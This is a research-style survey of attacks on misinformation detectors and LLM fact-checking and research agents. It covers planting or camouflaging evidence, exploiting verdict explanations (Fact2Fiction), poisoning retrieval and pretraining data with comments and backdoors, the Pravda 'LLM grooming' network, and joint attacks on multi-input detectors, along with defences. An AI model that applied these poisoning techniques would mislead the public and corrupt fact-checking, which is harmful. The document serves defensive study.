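4. **Verdict.** A model compares those passages with the claim and answers that they support it, refute it or don't settle it.

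A planted page has to come up in the search, beat genuine passages in the selection and then mislead the model. Selection goes by relevance, which favours the attacker, because a page written for one particular claim can match it more closely than an honest page written for another purpose. If a page that misses the selection has no effect, the attack's chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{selected}) \times P(\text{wrong verdict} \mid \text{selected})$$

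If the detector selects an attacker's page 90% of the time and the page misleads the model in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. The detector is more likely to select the page when an experimenter puts it directly into a small collection, so a high success rate in such a test may not hold in live search.

### Adding evidence and replacing it

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, tested the effect of adding false documents to the evidence collection. They used FEVER, a set of 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles. For each claim, they used Grover, a language model built to write news-like text, to generate ten supporting articles. Split into paragraphs, these articles added almost a million documents to a collection of 5.4 million.

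The table shows the accuracy of three detectors on claims that Wikipedia refutes or doesn't settle. The attacker tries to make the detectors accept these claims, so this is a promotion attack.

| Detector | Nothing planted | One planted sentence selected | Full attack | Only planted documents available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73% | 35% | 29% | 21% |
| KGAT | 71% | 34% | 29% | 23% |
| MLA | 76% | 61% | 52% | 29% |

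A single planted sentence caused most of the drop in accuracy for CorefBERT and KGAT. Claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes were easier targets. CorefBERT's accuracy on them fell from 72% to 18%, compared with a fall from 74% to 40% on claims that Wikipedia refutes. Existing evidence against a claim therefore gave some protection.

Two controls help explain the drop. When Du and colleagues replaced the planted sentences with random ones from Wikipedia, accuracy fell by only about 7%, so losing genuine evidence was a small part of the problem. They also tried 74 million real news articles that shared keywords with the claims. Accuracy fell by about three points, mainly because sentences from real news passed selection less often than Grover's (17% against 65%).

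The experiment made retrieval easy, though. The detectors search Wikipedia by the names in a claim, and Du and colleagues assumed the search would find any planted document that mentioned the same names. Grover also generated each article from the claim's exact wording, and for about 20% of claims it copied the claim into the article.

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) classifies attackers by what they can do to the evidence. An attacker with "add" access can only add new text alongside the existing evidence, while one with "replace" access can change the original. The attacker's aim can be camouflage, which hides the evidence that would settle a claim, or planting, which supplies evidence for the wrong answer.

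Their tests on KGAT, again with FEVER, show how much an attack's effect depends on the kind of access the attacker has. The table gives KGAT's accuracy after each attack. The "invisible characters" attack makes changes to the text that a reader can't see but that disrupt how the model processes it.

| Attack | True claims, replace | True claims, add | False claims, replace | False claims, add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
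| None | 89% | 89% | 71% | 71% |
| Camouflage: invisible characters | 40% | 88% | 50% | 71% |
| Camouflage: paraphrase that omits the key fact | 51% | 89% | 54% | 71% |
| Planting: evidence rewritten to agree with the claim | – | – | 49% | 51% |

Camouflage fails without replace access because the detector can still find the original. Planting works almost as well with add access as with replace access, so an attacker who can publish anywhere in the collection can do nearly as much as one who can edit the page that refutes them. Choosing the most convincing of several rewrites cut accuracy on false claims further, to 38%, with only two sentences added per claim. The attacks also worked about as well when the detector later received a paraphrase of the claim, so the attacker doesn't need to know the claim's exact wording.

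Planting was much weaker as a demotion attack. For 150 true claims, Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote contrary claims by hand and had a language model produce evidence for them. One true claim named the studio that released the film *Soul Food*. KGAT selected three planted sentences that named a different studio, but its confidence in the claim fell only from 96% to 86%. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that such models respond to any agreement with the claim and give little weight to evidence against it. That would explain why several opposing sentences may fail to demote a true claim even though one supporting sentence is enough to promote a false one.

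### Fact-checkers that divide a claim into questions

Newer systems use language models to break a claim into smaller questions, search for each one and combine the answers. This makes planting evidence harder, because a page that supports the whole claim may not match any of the smaller searches.

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on these systems. The attacker doesn't know the system's internal workings, but can submit the claim beforehand and read the verdict and its explanation. One language model divides the claim into questions, much as the system would, and uses the explanation to identify which mattered most. Another writes short pieces of evidence for each question, with more for the important ones.

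They tested two such systems, DEFAME and InFact, on real claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark that supplies each claim with its own collection of web evidence, averaging about 823 items. They used only claims that the system had already judged correctly, and added planted items equal to 1% to 8% of the collection, each limited to 30 words. "Verdict reversed" is the attack success rate as they define it, where success means a change from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round.

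| System | Items planted per claim | Planted share of retrieved evidence | Verdict reversed | Any wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | about 8 | 65% | 42% | 56% |
| DEFAME | about 66 | 95% | 64% | 75% |
| InFact | about 8 | 25% | 46% | 65% |
| InFact | about 66 | 83% | 60% | 77% |

When attackers planted about eight items, a quarter of what InFact retrieved was false, but the attack reversed nearly half of its verdicts. The share of planted text a system retrieves therefore doesn't reliably predict how often it will be wrong.

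For comparison, PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that writes evidence for the claim as a whole, reversed 34% of DEFAME's verdicts and 36% of InFact's with the same eight items. Planting the bare claim, or a statement that it was false, reversed 18% and 15%. Those last figures may include some verdicts that would have changed anyway, because He and colleagues ran the language models with a setting that makes their answers vary. Rerunning the systems with nothing planted would show how many. The success rate also combines promotion and demotion, so it doesn't show whether these systems resist demotion as KGAT does.

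The explanations that help people check a verdict also help the attacker. When the attack spread its items evenly instead of concentrating on the questions that the explanation stressed, success with eight items fell to about 34% on both systems. Ignoring the explanation when writing the evidence lowered success by only two or three points. Hiding the explanations would remove both advantages, though these figures don't cover that case, and human reviewers would lose the explanations too.

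### One misleading document in a research task

A research agent does more than a fact-checker. It plans a series of searches, takes notes and writes a long report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave such agents misleading documents on 100 research tasks. They invented one false conclusion per task, such as a feature that a chemistry program doesn't have, and checked by hand that all 100 were false. They then measured how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion, not counting reports that only mentioned or refuted it.

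They ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. The average results over the six combinations were:

| Misleading documents available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that adopted the false conclusion | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

The control with no documents rules out the possibility that the agents would have reached these conclusions anyway, which was already unlikely because hardly anyone would guess an invented software feature. Few published sources contradict invented facts, so the agents may do better on a disputed claim that journalists have already checked.

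Zhu and colleagues reported the two factors in the formula above separately. With one language model, WebThinker retrieved a misleading document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76% of those. With another, the figures were 98% and 51%. The overall rates of adopting a misleading conclusion were similar, at 55% and 50%, but better filtering of search results would help the second combination more because it retrieved a misleading document in almost every task.

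Documents that arrived in the first search misled the agent in 41% of reports, while those that arrived just before it wrote up its findings did so in 86%. Later searches apparently gave the agent a chance to correct itself. A document's position in the list of results made almost no difference.

The documents in the main test looked like scientific papers from leading institutions. An outsider can imitate the format but can't publish at a famous university's web address. When the same kind of paper came from an obscure source, adoption fell from 61% to 46%. For Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, it fell from 54% to 8%, so a commercial system may already give the source a lot of weight. But the Gemini test supplied the documents as local files, so the agent didn't have to find them on the web.

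These agents answered open questions rather than verifying claims, and none of them was a misinformation detector. The language models did much better when they checked documents one at a time. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all classified as misleading, and those five included the three that ran the agents.

### From a test collection to the open web

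All these experiments placed false text directly where the system would search. An attacker on the open web has to get a page crawled and indexed and then outrank everything else on the subject, which is much harder than competing with 823 stored items.

Adding text to a page that already ranks well avoids much of this difficulty. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* found that agents return to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages for many questions on a topic. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could lead agents to retrieve the attacker's text in 57% to 76% of runs and cite it in 38% to 51% of reports. The attacks promoted products and businesses, so these rates don't measure how often a fact-checker would reverse a verdict.

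The best-documented attempt at scale is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024, according to EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's counter-disinformation project. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network at about 150 sites and more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly republish Russian state media, officials and influencers under many names, and about 40 are Russian-language sites named after regions of Ukraine, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported.

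NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 10 chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. That figure alone doesn't show that the network caused the answers, because its articles are copies and a chatbot could have picked up the same story from the original source. Citations are stronger evidence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written by the researchers who named the tactic "LLM grooming", reports that NewsGuard and another research group confirmed that some major chatbots cited the network's pages.

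A citation shows that the chatbot retrieved the page, not that it learned from the page in training. Press reports often confuse the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) has "training data" in its headline but quotes NewsGuard as writing about "retrieved data". The difference matters because an operator can block a domain from retrieval within minutes, but removing what a model learned from it may require new training.

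### Labels, added examples and missing examples

An attacker can change a detector's training data in three ways, and each needs a different kind of access.

**Changing labels** requires influence over whoever or whatever assigns them. An outsider normally can't alter a fact-checker's database, but might be able to influence labels that a platform derives from user reports. When labels are assigned to whole sites, one wrong label affects every page from that site. In Castelo and colleagues' collection, labeling one unreliable site as reliable would mislabel about 90 pages.

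**Adding examples** requires only that the developer collects something the attacker can write. The attacker doesn't choose the label but can choose what goes with it. Suppose someone posts the same unusual phrase under hundreds of true stories, and a developer later trains a detector on those stories and comments. The detector may learn that the phrase indicates true news, and the attacker can then post it under a false story. Checking the labels won't reveal the attack, because they are all correct. This kind of hidden signal is called a backdoor. Wei and colleagues describe a version for detectors that use the sharing record, in which the signal is a pattern of shares.

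**Withholding examples** requires control only over the attacker's own material, as when a publisher blocks the collection of its articles.

### How a comment can reach a future language model

A comment can affect a detector that reads it under an article or retrieves it as evidence. It can also affect a detector built later, by becoming training text for the underlying language model. Language models learn from billions of web pages, and many of those pages contain comments.

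Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would happen. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and followed simulated comments through the steps that turn pages into training data:

$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

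About 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would put the attacker's text into the training data. Earlier work had found that 250 documents can be enough to give a language model a backdoor. To place that many, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages, which they could do with automated commenting.

The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. For good ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages instead of posting on live sites. The original comments had already passed moderators and spam filters, which might have blocked the attacker's.

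They then trained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before further training, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 64% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the amount of planted text, against 53% without it. After the usual training to follow instructions, it did so in only 54% to 55%, against 51% without the planted text. They used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, so this small gap is weak evidence of an effect.

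Changing a preference also took far more text than the 250 documents needed for a backdoor. The smallest amount tested was 0.001% of the training text, which for the largest model is about 520,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about eight million pages to place that many comments.

The study by Graf and colleagues makes it plausible that someone who can only post comments could influence the model underlying a future detector, but they didn't test misinformation detection, and nobody else has measured the effect on a detector's verdicts. A model biased toward Boeing might still judge a news story about Airbus correctly, and a detector that looks up evidence depends less on what its model learned in training.

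### What the defences lose on new events

New events are the hardest test for these defences, because reliable evidence is scarce at first.

**Restricted source lists** limit the system to retrieving from approved sites. This would keep out the Pravda network if no approved site republishes its material. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, dropping all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. Approving domains is not enough if outsiders can write on them. When Du and colleagues added a paraphrase of each claim to existing Wikipedia articles, CorefBERT's accuracy fell from 73% to 33%. The list would also have to exclude comments and recent public edits.

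The first accurate account of a new event may come from a witness or a small local outlet that isn't on the list. The system then has to report insufficient evidence, which is safer than a wrong verdict but doesn't stop a false story or confirm a true one.

**Independence checks** count separate origins instead of pages. If 150 sites repeat one state-media report, the system should treat them as one source. Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend combining independent sources and comparing their details. The three planted sentences about *Soul Food* named the same studio but gave release dates in 2004, 2009 and 2012, so comparing them would have exposed the conflict.

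Tests of related defences had mixed results. He et al. tried a filter that removes groups of suspiciously similar passages. With eight planted items, it cut reversed verdicts from 42% to 26% for DEFAME and from 46% to 27% for InFact, but both systems still gave some kind of wrong verdict on about 47% of claims. Zhu et al. instructed DeerFlow to rely on important claims only if primary or independent sources confirmed them. The rate at which it adopted the false conclusions fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the language model. With a second agent checking the finished report, the rate was 20–58%, but that agent searched the same contaminated collection, so the same documents could mislead it.

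It is hard to establish that sources are independent early in a story because genuine news also spreads by copying. Hundreds of newspapers may print one agency's report of an earthquake, and a strict check would count them as a single source. The voting bound for comments could apply here with one vote per origin, but it needs a lead of at least three votes to withstand even one planted origin, and a story that is an hour old may not have three origins in total.

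**Provenance records** show who published a text, when it appeared and what changed later. A system could use them to separate an article from the comments below it, or to ignore anything added after a claim began to spread. Ignoring later additions would stop Fact2Fiction, whose attacker writes the evidence after seeing the system's first verdict, but not someone who planted pages in advance on a subject that few others cover. For training data, Graf and colleagues propose, but don't test, treating comments separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates.

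A date rule, which rejects evidence published after a cut-off, fails on new events because nearly all the genuine evidence is also new. If a bridge collapses at noon and a false claim about the cause spreads at 12:10, the rule rejects the statement that engineers publish at 3:00. A record of who published the statement is still useful because the system can confirm that it came from the engineers, though not that it is correct.

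**Partitioned training** is the original use of Levine and Feizi's voting scheme. Suppose an operator divides 6,000 articles into 60 parts of 100 and trains a classifier on each. If all 60 classifiers agree on a verdict, an attacker who added up to 29 articles to the training set can't have reversed it. The operator should put all pages from one site in the same part, or one wrong site label could corrupt dozens of parts. The scheme suits small detectors, but training 60 large language models from scratch would be far too expensive for most operators. The scheme therefore does little against comments that reach such a model's original training data.

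The method also makes it harder to train the detector on a new subject. If the operator has 30 labelled articles on a new epidemic and spreads them over 60 parts, at least half the classifiers will be trained on none of them. If the operator puts all 30 in one part, the classifier trained on that part can learn from them, but it has only one vote in 60.

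## Detectors that combine sources, and attackers who control more than one

A detector can combine several inputs so that it doesn't rely on any one of them. Comments may expose a false story whose text looks professional, and the sharing record may expose one that nobody has commented on yet. But each extra input gives another group a way to influence the verdict. Adding comments and shares to a detector that reads only the article exposes it to manipulation by commenters and the owners of sharing accounts, as well as the publisher. Whether the extra inputs make the detector safer depends on how it combines them.

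### Three rules for combining verdicts

Suppose a platform runs separate detectors for an article's text, comments and sharing record. Each catches 80% of false articles and wrongly flags 10% of real ones, and their errors are independent. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The platform could flag an article if any detector flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do.

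Now let an attacker control the comment detector completely, so that it always gives the verdict the attacker wants. Under the majority rule, a false article normally escapes when at least two detectors miss it, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4\%$$

Once the comment detector always outputs "real", the article goes undetected if either of the other detectors misses it, and the probability of this rises to $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$. The table gives the same calculation for every rule. "Turned" is the share of correct verdicts that the attack reverses.

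| Rule | False articles missed: before | After promotion attack | Turned | Real articles flagged: before | After demotion attack | Turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags | 0.8% | 4% | 3% | 27.1% | 100% | 100% |
| All detectors flag | 48.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Majority flags | 10.4% | 36% | 29% | 2.8% | 19% | 17% |
| Text detector alone | 20% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

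When a flag from any one detector is enough, a promotion attack on one of them achieves little because the other two can still catch the false article. But a commenter can get every real article flagged. Even without an attack, if 50 of 1,000 articles are false, this rule flags nearly all 50 along with about 257 real ones. Requiring all three detectors to agree has the opposite weakness. A commenter can then block every flag, but can't get a real article flagged unless the other two detectors also flag it.

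The two extra inputs make the majority rule more accurate than the text detector in both directions when there is no attack, but they also make the platform easier to manipulate, so the rule does worse in both directions under attack.

Adding detectors doesn't remove this trade-off. Suppose the platform flags an article when at least $m$ of $n$ detectors flag it. An attacker needs to control $m$ detectors to guarantee that an article is demoted, and $n - m + 1$ to guarantee that one is promoted. The rule can tolerate one fewer in each case, which is $m - 1$ for demotion and $n - m$ for promotion. These tolerances always add up to $n - 1$. With three detectors they add up to two, and the platform can raise one only by lowering the other.

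Complete control is the worst case. If the attacker can reverse only half of the comment detector's correct verdicts, the increases in the table are half as large.

Assuming independence makes the combined rules look better than they would be in practice. Comments and shares often come from the same readers, and the detectors may have been trained on the same labels. If the comment and sharing detectors always agreed, they would outvote the text detector whenever it disagreed, and the majority would be no more accurate than either of them alone. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found a similar problem in language models, which can be misled by duplicated news reports that look independent.

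### Why one input can take over

Many published detectors combine their inputs in a single network, trained on the final label, rather than by voting. The network can then learn how the inputs relate, but it may also learn to rely on one and neglect the rest.

A detector with just two numbers as its input shows why. Let $u$ summarise the text and $v$ the comments, and let the detector estimate the probability $p$ that the article is false:

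$$p = \sigma(w_u u + w_v v), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_v} = (p - y)\,v$$

The detector learns the weights $w_u$ and $w_v$, $y$ is the correct label (1 for false), and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong estimate. The second equation shows how strongly each example changes the weight on the comments. At the start of training, $p$ is about 0.5, so a false article produces an error of 0.5. If the text alone soon brings $p$ to 0.98, the error falls to 0.02, and the example changes the weight on the comments only one twenty-fifth as strongly as before. The detector may then learn little from the comments, even if they are nearly as informative as the text.

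*Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in models that read an article's text and picture together. The input that gets less of the model's attention contributes less to the verdict and receives a weaker training signal. The paper's remedy, HMDR, boosts the weaker input during training and teaches the model to represent the text the same way when the picture changes, and vice versa.

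On complete articles from the news dataset FineFake, an ordinary fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 81.6 and HMDR had 81.7. Given only the pictures, the fine-tuned model scored 53.0 and HMDR scored 61.1. A platform that tested only complete articles would have missed this difference.

### Removing or replacing one input at a time

An operator can look for a dominant input in three ways, each of which answers a different question:

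- **Remove the input from the finished detector.** The loss of accuracy measures how much this detector depends on it.
- **Retrain the detector without the input.** The loss measures how much information the input adds that the others can't supply.
- **Replace the input with one from an article with the opposite label.** The share of correct verdicts that change gives a rough idea of what someone who wrote that input could achieve.

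The first two can give very different results, because a detector built around an input may do badly when that input is missing, as Dong and colleagues' detector EMIF did without comments. They also trained EMIF with a penalty for disagreement between the comments and the related news, and removing that penalty cut accuracy from 83.8% to 71.7%. On ordinary data, the penalty helps filter out irrelevant material. Under attack, it might let malicious comments affect how EMIF uses the related news, but Dong and colleagues did not test any attacks.

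Most of the other experiments use text and pictures. Both belong to the article, so they don't represent different attackers, but the experiments do show how a network handles a missing or misleading input. In *Towards Robust and Realible Multimodal Misinformation Recognition with Incomplete Modality*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) deleted words and covered parts of pictures in Weibo posts. The table gives accuracy.

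| Detector | Complete posts | 25% of text and 75% of picture missing | 75% of text and 25% of picture missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSLM | 92.3% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| MIMoE | 92.5% | 90.9% | 80.1% |
| LLaVA-13B | 83.0% | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| MMLNet | 95.2% | 90.2% | 92.6% |

The first three depended more on the text. MMLNet, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues designed and trained for incomplete posts, lost less than three points when most of the text was missing. In *MM-FusionNet* (2025), a detector with its picture input blanked out had an F1 of 0.919, close to the 0.917 of a text-only model. It still scored 0.887 with the text blanked out, so neither input was essential.

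Older detectors could depend on pictures instead. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, swapped text and pictures between real and false tweets about the same event. Changing the text made little difference, but when they gave false tweets pictures from real ones, accuracy fell to 6.44%. Someone with a genuine photograph of the event could have got nearly any false text past the detector. So an operator can't assume that a detector relies mostly on text, and has to test each one.

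Qian and colleagues point out that a detector may be right to change its verdict in a removal test, because a false post may combine a true sentence with a genuine but unrelated photograph. FineFake's test set has 295 such posts. The ordinary fine-tuned model recognised the remaining text as real in only 21% of them and the remaining picture in 25%. HMDR raised these figures to 44% and 65%, but its detection of fabricated pictures fell from 71% to 41%.

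Four other detectors in the same study were trained only on complete posts. When given FineFake pictures without the rest of the post, they labeled nearly all of them fake, including at least 98% of the genuine ones. A detector may therefore score poorly after an input is removed because it handles missing input badly, rather than because the removed input contained useful information.

Replacing an article's comments and shares doesn't change whether the article is true, so its label stays correct. It does exaggerate an outsider's power, since a real commenter can only add. The operator should also run the attacks described in earlier sections, because an attacker might write something more damaging than text taken from another article.

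### When one attacked input outweighs the clean ones

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested models that take three inputs by attacking one input at a time. None of their tasks involved misinformation, but one was to decide whether a clip from a film review was positive or negative from its words, sound and video. A model trained on all three was right 79.8% of the time. After an attack that changed one word per sentence, it was right 39.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model trained on only the sound and video was right 69.8% of the time, so under this attack, including the words made the predictions much less accurate.

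Averaging separate models didn't help, as accuracy fell from 78.1% to 35.5% under the same attack. As with comment scores that have no limit, one extreme score can outweigh two moderate ones in an average, but not in a majority vote.

Yang and colleagues' defence adds an "odd-one-out" network, which compares the three inputs and estimates which, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The model then relies mainly on the remaining two. This raised accuracy under the word attack to 66.1% without reducing accuracy on unaltered clips, even though the attacker knew the defence.

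This defence would be harder to use in a misinformation detector. Disagreement between inputs is often the sign that a story is false, as when a genuine photograph has a misleading caption, so ignoring the input that disagrees could discard the best evidence. The defence also assumes that the attacker controls only one input. Someone who controls both comments and shares could make them agree with each other, and the unaltered text would then be the input that disagrees. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several inputs to future work.

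### Publishers who also run accounts

Accounts on most social media sites can both comment and share, so an attacker who buys accounts for one purpose can also use them for the other. In the invented example, this attacker controls two of the three votes and so decides every majority verdict. If one vote is enough to flag an article, the text detector still catches 80% of false articles, but the attacker can get any real article flagged. If all three detectors must agree to flag an article, the attacker can get only 10% of real articles flagged but can clear every false one.

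Because outsiders can't edit an article's text, a platform can limit their ability to get real articles flagged by requiring the text detector and at least one other detector to agree. Without an attack, this rule catches 77% of false articles and flags 1.9% of real ones. An outsider who controls all the comments and shares can raise the share of real articles flagged only to 10%. But the same attacker can keep every false article from being flagged, so the platform would need another safeguard against the promotion of false articles.

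The publisher of a false story can also rewrite its text. This control is limited because the article still has to make its claim, but partial control of each input may be enough for a joint attacker. Suppose one network adds up evidence from all three inputs and flags an article if the total is above zero. A false article has a total of 2.0, and the attacker can lower each input's contribution by at most 0.8. Attacking any two inputs leaves a total of at least 0.4, so the article stays flagged. Attacking all three can bring the total as low as −0.4, and the article is no longer flagged. The detector would therefore pass tests of each single attack and of every pair, yet still be vulnerable to all three together.

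There seems to be no published experiment in which one attacker rewrites an article, comments on it and shares it from accounts the attacker controls. Zhu and colleagues came closest with GAFSI, which chooses the accounts that share an item and the text that accompanies each share, but does not change the article. Wei and colleagues describe simulations in which language-model agents coordinate posts and comments over several rounds, but they present these simulations as studies of long-running campaigns.

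Attacks on models that recognise hateful memes give some idea of what to expect when an attacker controls both text and pictures. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker who had the training data but not the target model. Among memes the models had first classified correctly, altered pictures caused errors in 44% of cases on average, and altered text in 16% to 19%. If the two attacks had worked independently, combining them would have caused errors in about 54%. The combined attack reached 73% against one model and 67% against another, although neither model had been unusually weak against the separate attacks.

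This suggests that joint attacks can do more than the separate results imply. However, the comparison sets the two worst results against averages, and the models were only 60% to 70% accurate before any attack. Evtimov and colleagues also made the picture and text changes separately before combining them, so an attacker who designed them together might do better.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with fake news. In one example, a detector still caught a false tweet when only its picture or only its text was changed, but missed it when both were. Across five detectors, the joint attack lowered accuracy from above 70% to around 40%. But they also report accuracy of about 30% after attacks on pictures alone, so it is unclear how much the text changes added.

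### Sending disagreements to human reviewers

A platform could accept a verdict only when all three detectors agree, and send the articles they disagree on to human reviewers. In the invented example, reviewers would receive 281 of the 1,000 articles, and only 24 of those articles would be false.

An attacker who controls the comment detector could now rarely force a wrong verdict. Only 4% of attacked false articles would pass without review, and the platform would automatically flag only 1% of attacked real ones. But the attacker could send almost any article to review, since 96% of attacked false articles and 99% of attacked real ones would go there.

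An attacker can overload reviewers by posting comments that send real articles to review. Suppose reviewers can check 300 articles a day, just above the normal load, and an attacker comments on 100 real articles a day. Of these, 27 would have gone to review anyway, and the comments send another 72, raising the load to about 353. The backlog grows by 53 a day and exceeds a full day's work within a week. A publisher could use this to delay the review of its own false story by attacking only other people's articles.

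Which attacker benefits from the delay depends on what the platform does with the article in the meantime. If the article spreads normally during the delay, a promotion attack has succeeded for the hours or days that matter most. If the platform shows it to fewer people, as Meta says it may do with suspected misinformation, a demotion attack has succeeded. Abstaining therefore works as a temporary verdict, and the platform has to choose which error it would rather make.

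Reviewing articles in order of their likely reach would keep many obscure ones from delaying an important one, though an attacker could respond by targeting popular articles. The platform could also set a deadline, after which it relies on one detector. The text detector is a reasonable choice when outsiders attack a newspaper article, but not when a publisher has rewritten a false story to pass it. Reviewers would benefit from knowing which input caused the disagreement and when. A comment verdict that changed after 20 new accounts arrived within an hour deserves less weight than one that developed over a day. Wei and colleagues list human review that others can audit as an open problem.

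Disagreement between the detectors gives no warning when the attacker controls every input. A publisher who has rewritten the article, posted the comments and arranged the shares can make all three detectors classify the article as real, so no reviewer sees it. The platform would also have to check some unanimous verdicts. In the example, a random 2% sample would add about 14 articles a day. It would probably miss any particular false story, but a publisher who got 50 past the detectors would have a 64% chance of having at least one checked ($1 - 0.98^{50}$).
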